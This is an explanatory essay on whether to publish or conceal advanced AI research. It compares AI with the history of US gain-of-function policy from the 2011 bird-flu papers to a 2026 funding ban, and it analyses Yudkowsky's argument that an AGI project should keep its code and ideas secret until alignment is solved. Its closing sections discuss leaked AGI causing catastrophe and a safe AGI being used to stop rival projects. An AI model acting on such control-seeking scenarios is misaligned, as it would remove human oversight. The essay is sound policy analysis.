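# Publishing research on advanced AI: dual-use risks, the gain-of-function comparison and the spread of key algorithms

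## What can leak from an AI project, and why it might matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers worry that a method for building AGI may spread before anyone has a method for making it safe. Any developer with the method and enough computers could then build a system that nobody knows how to control.

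Researchers divide the work into capabilities research, which enables AI systems to do more, and alignment research, which tries to make a system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Few people assume that safety will keep up by itself. Singapore convened the meeting behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) to attract investment in safety research so that it would keep pace with capabilities.

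The two kinds of research also overlap, so safety work is part of the dispute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment technique, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American policy institute RAND, concludes that a rival who stole the technique before its inventors described it publicly would have greatly improved the usability and alignment of every language model it went on to train.

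### What a project holds

An outsider might want any of six things from an AI project, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to pass on: the knowledge that something is possible, the idea behind it, the evidence that the idea works, the recipe for applying it, the source code, and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

The knowledge that something is possible leaks as soon as a project shows its product. Bostrom (2011) gives the example of the nuclear bomb in *Information Hazards*, a philosophical catalogue of the harm that true information can do. Once one country has demonstrated a bomb, others are more likely to attempt one and succeed. They learn from the demonstration that the effort can pay off, but little about how to build a bomb, so they still need the idea and everything that comes after it. In AI, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning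 models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, as a concept that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer.

An idea can be short enough to state in a sentence. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, lets a model relate all the words of a passage to one another at once instead of reading them in sequence. Participants in a May 2025 RAND workshop said that an insight of this size could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A competent team that hears the idea can start experimenting the next day, but it does not know whether the idea will work in a large model, and it needs researchers who can build a working system from it.

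Experimental evidence removes some of the doubt about whether an idea works. Developers have more ideas than they can test at full size, so results showing that one works are useful even to a team that had already thought of it. Scaling laws, for example, are measured regularities that link a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Developers use them to plan expensive training runs. An outsider with this evidence can skip many failed experiments, but still has to find settings that work on their own machines.

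Those settings are part of the recipe, along with the mix of training data and much practical know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose recipe reaches a given level of capability with far less compute than its competitors use, and they value that recipe at hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. The figure is hypothetical, but it gives an idea of the stakes. A recipe is hard to guard because it exists in code, internal documents and its developers' memories. Anyone who gets it can train a comparable model without repeating the research if they have the compute, data and engineers. If they don't, they can sell the recipe to someone better equipped or use part of it to close a particular gap.

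Better methods helped the Chinese company DeepSeek train its models cheaply, but it already owned expensive hardware. RAND's researchers cite reports that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on roughly a tenth of the compute and money, and they attribute this at least partly to algorithmic innovation. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

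Source code saves an outsider much of the engineering. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines, which is too long to pass on in conversation, but a thief can copy it from a developer's laptop. The thief still needs compute, data and enough skilled staff to adapt the code to their own hardware. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that less capable readers struggle to apply published research that comes without code or tools, although a paper published without them often prompts somebody else to write them.

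Weights are the easiest asset for a recipient to use. Whoever has them can run the model at once and fine-tune it (train it a little further for their own purposes). Both require hardware but no large training run. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) deals only with weights, on the grounds that a thief would gain an almost unrestrained ability to abuse the model. Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND studies, said in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that weights are attractive because they are the end product of the compute, the data and the algorithmic improvements. He cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid paying.

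Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a project should guard its weights first and worry less about leaks through conversation, because they see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model, which newer models will overtake. They also cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

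But most people couldn't use a method for training a frontier model. Shevlane and Dafoe place the actors who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. If AGI takes enormous training runs, the zone for an AGI method contains large companies and states but hardly any lone criminals, though it is much wider if AGI needs little compute. Some methods already take few resources to use. A small team can strengthen an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with a better way of prompting or fine-tuning it.

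### Three ways out

Any of these things can reach outsiders if the project publishes it, if it leaks or someone steals it, or if another team works it out independently.

Publication is a matter of degree. A laboratory can release a basic result but keep the code, or release the code but keep the weights. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) points out that, despite their norms of openness, AI researchers often publish too little of their models, data and code for anyone to replicate the work easily. But holding back one item may achieve little once the items before it are public. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it initially withheld the weights of the larger versions for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show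 that a malicious actor could do the same.

Leaks and theft depend on people at least as much as on computers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an adversary could obtain an insight. The twenty experts they consulted rated recruiting insiders and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. These were yes-or-no judgements, and no count of actual thefts supports them, but they are plausible because some insights are simple enough to remember and pass on. Employees also reveal information unintentionally, in conference talks or over dinner. Once a product is on the market, competitors can infer part of its design by studying its answers and response times.

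Independent rediscovery requires no contact with the project, since two teams that have read the same papers may arrive at the same next step. RAND's researchers say an insight has a "shelf life", which ends when a better technique replaces it or somebody else finds it. They think this can take anywhere from weeks to years.

Secrecy can keep a method from spreading through publication or leaks, but at most until another team discovers it independently. A project that hides its method but demonstrates the result may even speed up that discovery, since its rivals then know there is something to find.

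### Information hazards

The usual name for this kind of risk is Bostrom's term "information hazard", which means a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the many types he lists bear directly on AI research.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the source code and weights of an AI model. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A compact algorithmic insight would also be an idea hazard. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea, even one already published. If experts focus their public discussions on defence against viral attacks, an adversary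 may infer that viruses make promising weapons. An AI laboratory could have a similar effect by inadvertently revealing which of the thousands of published methods it takes seriously.

Trying to conceal an idea can itself create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. It is hard to estimate from the well-known cases how often this happens. The public hears about the suppressions that backfired, while successful ones leave no trace, according to one of the summaries of writing on information hazards collected by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future.

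Bostrom's catalogue is not an argument for secrecy, either. He did not try to estimate how common or serious the hazards are, and he thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information are so large.

### Misuse and accident

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Biologists have argued about it for longer than AI researchers have, most fiercely over gain-of-function research, in which they give an organism a new or stronger trait, such as a pathogen's ability to spread. Nonlinear reproduces a definition from the life sciences that covers knowledge someone could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety. The word "misapply" suggests someone who intends harm, and much of the writing on AI publication also focuses on such people. Shevlane and Dafoe, for instance, analyze only direct, intentional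 use, and leave aside technology that people use incautiously or that contains an unsafe defect.

The worry about AGI is largely about accidents, in which a developer who means no harm trains a powerful system, fails to align it, and causes a disaster. One of Nonlinear's summaries, on risks from biology, lists bad actors and careless actors separately, both for dangerous ideas and for the details of how to carry them out. Bostrom's category of "development hazard" includes both technology that is likely to cause a severe accident and technology that lends itself to abuse.

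Treating misuse and accidents as one risk causes confusion, because they call for different precautions. To prevent misuse, a project can try to share its results only with well-intentioned people. That does not prevent accidents, which an honest competitor may cause by rushing. The two risks also differ in what most needs guarding. Trained weights are most useful to a criminal, but an accident with AGI requires a developer who can train such a system, and that developer has more use for the method.

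Published alignment research also has opposite effects in the two cases. A careless developer wants to avoid an accident, so he has good reason to adopt a cheap safety technique. The same technique may help a malicious developer do harm, because it makes a system more reliably do what its user intends.

### Three positions

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour secrecy. They want AGI to come from a project that keeps its ideas, code and results inside a trusted group and has enough of a lead to spend time on safety (Yudkowsky 2022, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, drafted in 2017). Defenders of open publication reply that determined outsiders will obtain the knowledge anyway, that researchers need it to build defences, and that secrecy hands control of AI to a few rich laboratories and countries. A third group, including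 Shevlane and Dafoe, and Whittlestone and Ovadya, would decide what to release, when, and to whom by weighing the likely harm and benefit of particular results.

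## How biology has governed gain-of-function research

In 2011, two teams made a strain of bird flu more contagious and wanted to publish their methods, so biologists had to choose whether to release them in full, in part or not at all. The dispute over the teams' papers led the US government to write a series of rules for gain-of-function research. In July 2026, the government announced that it would stop funding the most dangerous kind.

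### Two papers on bird flu

The strain was H5N1, which was devastating bird populations. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) puts the death rate at over 50% among the few people who had caught it, probably through direct contact with birds. The virus did not spread between people, but health officials worried that it might mutate so that it could.

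Influenza affects ferrets much as it affects people, so researchers use the animals to judge how a strain might spread among humans. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo each altered H5N1 until it could spread through the air between ferrets. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they were looking for genetic markers of spread among mammals. Health agencies could then watch for those markers in viruses collected from birds. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* notes that both teams worked under a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

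Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark the press played up. He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both drafts. It had no legal power to block or change them and no precedent to follow. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had yet withheld the results of a publicly funded project after submission because of dual-use risk.

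In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the likely benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The risk of an accident at another laboratory repeating the work was a secondary concern, at least at first. Under the plan, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes it, selected researchers would still have received the full methods.

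Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues responded in January 2012 by agreeing to stop such experiments for 60 days. They defended the work as safe and important but wanted time for a public discussion. The moratorium covered only research that would make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and the researchers kept it up for a year.

The plan for partial release did not last as long. Governments and journals had no working system for deciding who should receive the missing details, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. Fouchier also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. In March the board looked at revised versions of the papers and reversed itself. It voted to recommend full publication of both, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

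The Dutch government then held that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal counted as an export of sensitive technology under European Union rules, and that he needed a licence. He disagreed because the rules exempt basic scientific research, but he applied under protest and the government granted the licence in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court later sided with the government, but an appeal court set that judgment aside without settling whether the rules applied.

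### What the experiments are for

Supporters of gain-of-function experiments want to anticipate what a virus might do. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and one of the best-known critics of the research, gave a fair summary of their argument in an interview with Persuasion. Viruses constantly mutate as they spread, so a dangerous change produced in the laboratory shows researchers what could also arise in nature.

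Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) describes a 2018 project that followed this reasoning. A researcher named Sutton had found that another bird flu, H7N9, could sometimes spread between ferrets in adjacent cages and picked up new mutations on the way. He proposed to put those mutations into the virus deliberately and measure how well it then infected ferrets. If the mutations mattered, health agencies would know which strains of H7N9 to worry about.

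Lipsitch doubts that such findings generalise. A mutation that makes one strain contagious may do nothing in a slightly different strain, in which case surveillance for it will raise false alarms and miss real threats. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, adds that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. He notes in *The Fauci factor* that the pandemic that followed the H5N1 experiments came from a coronavirus. That is a fair objection to anyone who promised prediction, but it is weak evidence on whether the H5N1 results would help if H5N1 started to spread among people.

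Defenders also point to vaccines. Zimmer and Gorman (2021) describe how, in 1937, researchers passed the yellow fever virus through chicken cells until it could no longer cause disease in people, which led to a vaccine. This was gain-of-function research in the broad sense, since the virus adapted to a new host. But it made the virus safer for people, so it is weak evidence for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Wain-Hobson thinks defenders often blur this distinction. He also argues that Fouchier and Kawaoka could have made their point about mutation with a harmless virus.

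At a National Academies symposium, a participant named Charo observed that speakers kept switching between asking how valuable the research is overall and asking how much it adds to other work on the same problem. The second question matters more for policy. Suppose that ferret experiments improve the choice of flu strains for next year's vaccine. Health agencies already monitor circulating strains for that purpose, so the benefit of the experiments is only the improvement over monitoring alone. Likewise, the relevant risk is what the experiments add to the existing risk of laboratory accidents with ordinary pathogens.

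### How likely is an escape?

Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, argued in 2012 that the benefits of the experiments outweighed the risks, partly because a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature. But even if nature is the bigger threat, an experiment is worth doing only if it reduces that threat by more than the risk it adds. Wain-Hobson complains that nobody had made this calculation before the experiments.

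In 2014 Lipsitch and another epidemiologist, Alison Galvani, tried to estimate the added risk. Their paper, described in Genetic Literacy Project's *“Outbreak” redux* (2014), started from the rate of accidental infections among staff at American high-containment laboratories, which was about two per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an average of 0.2 infections, so the chance of at least one is nearly 20%.

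Most laboratory infections would end with the worker or a few contacts. Later in 2014, Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, put the chance that an infection with a highly contagious flu would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. They multiplied this by the rate of infection to get a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a laboratory would cause a pandemic in any one year. Because a flu pandemic could kill many millions of people, they calculated an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths for each year that a single laboratory did such work.

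Fouchier rejected the estimate. He argued that an average over many laboratories and microbes did not apply to his own laboratory, which had vaccinated its staff and kept infected ferrets in sealed cabinets inside a high-containment facility. He considered these safeguards one by one and concluded that the risk was negligible.

Much of the disagreement is about which record to use. The American average includes laboratories with weaker precautions than Fouchier's, but his figure depends on the safeguards working as designed, and a single mistake, such as mislabelling a sample, can defeat several of them at once. In 2014 the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported mistakes of this kind at some of the best American laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax in place of inactivated samples, accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1, and discovered vials of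 smallpox virus that should have been gone for 35 years. None of these incidents involved an enhanced virus or caused an outbreak, so they can't be used to estimate how often a pandemic would result, but they suggest that Fouchier's method underestimates the risk.

Lipsitch and Galvani also cited the H1N1 flu of 1977, which they attributed to a laboratory accident. Wain-Hobson thinks it may have come from an inadequately weakened vaccine. In either case researchers would have caused an epidemic, but a vaccine origin would be weaker evidence about the safety of sealed laboratories. The origin of COVID-19 is even less certain. Epstein finds no definitive evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin.

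The risk of misuse is harder to quantify. A terrorist or a state would need the skill to apply a published method, and nobody has a record of attempts from which to calculate a rate. In 2011, the advisory board and its critics therefore had to rely on judgement.

### Reviews before funding

In March 2012, shortly after the board's second vote, the US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research in the life sciences. It applied to federally funded projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, if researchers could reasonably expect one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or easier to spread. The funding agency had to weigh the risks and benefits and could refuse funding. The policy would have covered the ferret experiments. But Epstein points out that it held research that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than research with much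 milder dangers.

A stricter framework for H5N1 followed in February 2013. Before an agency could fund a project expected to make the virus spread through the air between mammals, officials above it at the Department of Health and Human Services had to approve the work. The researchers had to show that the question was important for public health, that no safer method could answer it, and that the resulting virus could arise through natural evolution.

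Epstein calls this last condition the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. If a virus would never arise in nature, studying it does little to prepare for a natural pandemic, but its escape could cause a pandemic that would not otherwise happen.

The accidents of 2014 reopened the argument. One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its results were too unpredictable for an accurate assessment.

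In October 2014 the White House suspended federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause affected 18 studies, according to Zimmer and Gorman. An agency head could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause lasted more than three years, while the National Academies held two symposia, a contractor analysed risks and benefits, and the advisory board worked on recommendations.

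The department lifted its part of the pause in December 2017 with a new framework, known as P3CO. Previous rules had mostly relied on lists of pathogens. P3CO instead required departmental review of experiments likely to produce an enhanced pathogen that was likely to be highly virulent and to spread uncontrollably among people, whether or not the starting material was already dangerous. Surveillance and vaccine work were exempt. The framework kept a looser form of the "No Blue Sky" principle, which required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic.

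The department reviewed only four projects under this framework in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded one without its most dangerous experiments, and rejected the fourth. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. But if they understood it, most of the relevant research was not being reviewed.

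Definitions also caused trouble in the dispute over the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH had funded researchers there to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses and test the resulting viruses in mice with human receptors. In July 2021 Senator Rand Paul told Fauci at a hearing that this was gain-of-function research, and Fauci insisted that it was not. Epstein thinks Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required review under the 2017 framework. NIH had decided that the Wuhan project did not require that review.

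The government combined its separate policies into one in May 2024. The new policy covered pathogens that would cause moderate as well as severe disease, and it ended the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Anita Cicero wrote that it would do much to improve oversight, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024). Epstein also thought it was an improvement in most respects, but he could not explain why its drafters had dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. Without that principle, a researcher could argue that basic knowledge about an improbable virus might one day be valuable enough to justify the risk.

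### From review to prohibition

President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy in May 2025, just as it was due to take effect. His Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" until the new rules were ready. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, protested that NIH had suspended dozens of grants, some for research that scientists had long considered essential to public health.

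Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed its deadline for the new policy, and that some critics of gain-of-function research feared there would be no meaningful restrictions. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, saw no practical reason for the delay.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July 2026, and officials released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

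- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
- making it resist drugs or other treatments, or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

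The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can still be funded, but an independent federal body must first review each project and advise that it falls outside the ban. The researcher must also submit a plan for changing the experiment so that none of the seven outcomes occurs. If a project might fall under the ban anyway, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

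The policy binds researchers who receive or apply for federal money for the life sciences, the institutions that receive it, and the agencies that provide it. These institutions must also look for dangerous projects they fund from other sources and report them every year, although the policy does not forbid such projects. Violators can lose their current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Companies that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research in the United States.

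Purely computational work is mostly outside the ban. A researcher can build models and software, and even design a new biological agent on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. This leaves a gap if the design itself is dangerous, because another laboratory could use it to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project.

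Bhattacharya defended the ban in the *Wall Street Journal* with a story about the physicist Enrico Fermi, who calculated the chance that the first nuclear chain reaction would blow up Chicago and went ahead only after finding it to be zero. Biologists seldom have a theory that allows such a calculation. If they had to prove zero risk, they could do very little research on pathogens. The ban's effect therefore depends heavily on how reviewers interpret "substantial risk".

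ASM (2026) objected that the policy's categories are so broad that it will weaken the country's response to infectious disease. It also found the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. The wording supports this second complaint, because researchers must distinguish experiments with a "substantial risk" of an outcome, which are banned, from those that "could potentially" lead to it, which are not. Those who guess wrong may lose years of funding, so cautious scientists may avoid even permitted work. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* she thought the policy was meant to have this chilling effect.

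W. Ian Lipkin, a virologist, and Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people make decisions about risk, made a broader objection in the *Baltimore Sun* on 16 August 2026. They argued that knowing how genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent is essential for detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could become pandemics. They said researchers already had to show great benefits and submit their safety plans to rigorous review, and had a personal interest in getting those plans right, since they would be the first to fall ill if the plans failed. They also warned that closing a laboratory is hard to reverse, because its staff disperse and its specimens die.

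Wain-Hobson replied that they had confused gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind that the policy bans. He asked for one example of the dangerous kind helping to develop a test, drug or vaccine. He has a point about scope, since the policy expressly allows the development of medical countermeasures. The four reviews in seven years also make it hard to believe that the old system rigorously examined every risky experiment, though local safety committees may have looked at many more. But the warning about lost expertise still applies, because laboratories that do useful and fairly safe work could also close if agencies interpret the seven outcomes broadly.

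How broadly they interpret them will depend on guidance, and the policy sets deadlines for it. Agencies have until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body, until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, and until January 2027 to write their own detailed rules. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the agencies have issued those rules and set up the reviews.

### Experiments, funding and publication

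Few of these rules governed experiments directly. The H5N1 moratorium did, but it was voluntary. The United States also regulates laboratories that handle certain listed pathogens and toxins, whoever funds the work. Other parts of the oversight system are best-practice guidance or apply only to federally funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. In August 2026, NIH (2026) published a draft policy that would extend its laboratory safety guidelines from genetically modified material to all biological hazards.

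The policies written specifically for gain-of-function research, from 2012 to 2026, relied on control of research funding. The US government could therefore influence most academic laboratories before an experiment began, when there was no dangerous result to hide, but it had almost no influence over private companies, or over foreign laboratories that took no American money.

None of these policies gave officials a general power to block a paper's publication. Under the 2013 framework, researchers had to expect to share their results broadly, because the public would otherwise gain little in return for the risk. The 2017 framework called for "responsible" communication, which made it possible to withhold details. Under the 2026 policy, a project's safety plan may require its researchers to alert a journal before they submit a paper, and institutions must avoid releasing information that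 compromises national security. But the policy only suggests that journals consider a stricter review for such papers. According to ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

More than 100 researchers proposed a narrower restriction in *Science* in February 2026. They would limit access to a small set of pathogen data and leave other biological data open. They worried mainly that AI models trained on the restricted data could learn what makes a virus more dangerous. Approved researchers could still use the data, much as the advisory board had wanted selected scientists to see the full H5N1 methods. Such a system would need a trusted way to decide who gets access, which the board's plan lacked in 2012.

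Cases of withheld results are rare. In 2013 Californian researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin and left out its genetic sequence, because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. The sequence has since become public. The H5N1 papers came closer than most to lasting restriction. An advisory board opposed full publication and a government demanded an export licence, but both papers appeared in full within about six months of the board's first vote.

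## The case for secrecy until alignment is solved

In 2011 the biosecurity board objected only to publishing the detailed methods in the H5N1 papers, not the results. Yudkowsky wants an AGI project to hide much more, including its code, its design, the lessons it learns and many of its ideas, until it has made its system safe.

Yudkowsky wrote this in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, did not publish it until May 2022. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in a comment under the text that staff had wanted to release it for years but had never managed a revision they were happy with.

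### A year with a dangerous system

Yudkowsky expects the first careful project that builds AGI to spend at least a year with a system it cannot yet trust. During that time, the developers would restrict what the system can do and give up some capability to make its workings easier to understand. Anyone who obtained the code could undo these precautions and run the system at full power, which he thinks could immediately destroy the world.

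He therefore thinks a public leak of the code during that year would certainly end in disaster. A leak to a few intelligence agencies or commercial spies would very probably end the same way, because at least one government would misjudge the danger and each would fear the others.

Outsiders might not need a project's code to copy it. Yudkowsky expects that if the key ideas and the lessons behind the design leaked, others could build an unsafe AGI with 10% as much labour, and sooner. He does not explain how he arrived at 10%. The saving could plausibly be large, since a copier can skip the project's failed experiments as well as its safety work, but nobody has measured it for AGI.

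The dangerous year ends when the system can safely perform the limited task of preventing anyone else from destroying the world soon afterwards. A summary of MIRI's strategy from 2017, which Bensinger quotes under Yudkowsky's document, describes an AGI that can safely automate a small set of scientific and engineering tasks, just enough to end the period of acute risk. Without such a step, secrecy would only postpone the disaster until another project built AGI independently. The step would also give whoever commands the project a veto over what anyone else does with AGI, which is one reason Yudkowsky insists on trustworthy command as well as secrecy.

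### Grades of closure and security

Yudkowsky scores a project on six conditions, two of which concern secrecy. Closure is whether the organisation can keep its ideas, code and results inside a trusted group, and operational security is whether it can stop outsiders from taking them. The other four are trustworthy command, commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how hard alignment is, and enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious competitors.

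| Grade | Closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Researchers may decline to publish a discovery, at moderate personal cost | Random people cannot wander through the building |
| Improving | A closed group inside the project keeps code, designs and lessons to itself, with the leaders' approval | Encryption and confidentiality agreements keep out amateurs |
| Adequate | Everyone on the project agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort |
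| Excellent | (no such grade) | Military-grade security |

Adequate security would require everyone on the project to pass screening like that for a government security clearance. The code would run on computers with no connection to outside networks, in a guarded server room, not on a commercial cloud service.

When asked for several grades, Yudkowsky preferred to divide projects into adequate and inadequate. A combined project is only as good as its weaker part. For example, if a fully closed project merges with one that has only a closed group inside it, the result is a closed group within an open organisation, which he considers inadequate. The owners can also be a weak point, so an adequate project's board would accept that the technical leaders had prepared to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to release the AI to the public.

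He has doubts about the highest grade of security because only a state could provide it, and he does not expect a project under state protection to keep a trustworthy command or a commitment to the common good. A project following his advice would therefore have to resist foreign intelligence services without coming under its own government's control, and he does not explain how it could do so.

### The argument step by step

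Yudkowsky did not lay out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. A careful project will have AGI for a year or more before it can make the system safe.
2. During that time, anyone with the code could quickly turn it into a system that causes a catastrophe.
3. If several others get the code or the means to write it, at least one of them will run it unsafely.
4. The key ideas alone would greatly reduce the work that a competitor needs to build an unsafe AGI.
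5. Without a leak, the project's lead time (how long it stays ahead of its nearest competitor) is longer than the time it needs for safety.
6. Once its system is safe, the project can use it to stop others from building a dangerous one.

It follows that the project has to keep both its code and its key ideas secret at least until the system is safe.

Suppose a careful project reaches AGI in year 2 and makes it safe in year 3, which is the one-year gap in the first premise. A rival with 200 researchers starts at the same time and needs 1,000 researcher-years of work to build an unsafe AGI, so it finishes in year 5. By then the project has had a safe system for two years, as the fifth premise requires, and can use it to stop the rival.

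If the key ideas leak in year 2, the rival has less work left to do, as the fourth premise holds. In this example, applying Yudkowsky's 10% to the rival's 1,000 researcher-years leaves 100. The rival starts again from the leaked design, and its 200 researchers do that work in six months. It finishes in year 2.5, half a year before the careful project has made its own system safe. If the code itself leaks, the rival needs no research and could have a dangerous system in year 2, which is the second premise.

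In this invented example, the rival arrives three years after the careful project if nothing leaks, and six months after if something does. If the safety work took less than six months, the careful project would finish in time despite a leak. If it took more than three years, the rival would arrive too early even without one. Secrecy changes the outcome only if the work takes between six months and three years, so someone who thinks alignment will take a decade can accept all of Yudkowsky's fears about leaks and still doubt that secrecy would prevent a disaster.

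The result also depends on how much work the leak saves the rival. If the leaked ideas left 200 researcher-years of work instead of 100, the rival would need a full year and would finish at the same time as the careful project. The example counts only researchers' time, but a shortage of computers could also slow the rival down.

The example assigns no number to the third premise, that somebody would run the system unsafely. Yudkowsky defended this premise in a September 2021 online chat, transcribed in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He imagined the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each stealing a copy of the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France passes it to three French companies, and everybody dies.

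The story is speculative, but its reasoning is sound. Suppose each holder of the code has a 10% chance of running it, whatever the others do. With four holders, the chance that at least one runs it is about 34%, and with ten it is about 65%. Governments that understood the danger might restrain one another, which would lower these figures, but fear that a rival was about to use the code would raise them.

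The last premise is the most technically demanding, because the project needs an AGI powerful enough to stop every other project but limited enough for its developers to control. By 2021 Yudkowsky himself doubted that anyone could align a system that powerful before a competitor caught up, which he thought would take three months to two years.

### MIRI's private research

MIRI applied a version of this policy to its own research in November 2018, when it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described the institute as the first to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision was useful at least because it would produce data on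 the consequences.

MIRI wanted to understand concepts such as optimisation well enough for researchers to aim a powerful system at a chosen task. It called this work "deconfusion" and was not building AGI itself. As part of the new programme, it looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a neural network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. It hoped to find a foundation for AI that would be transparent and easier to align from the start.

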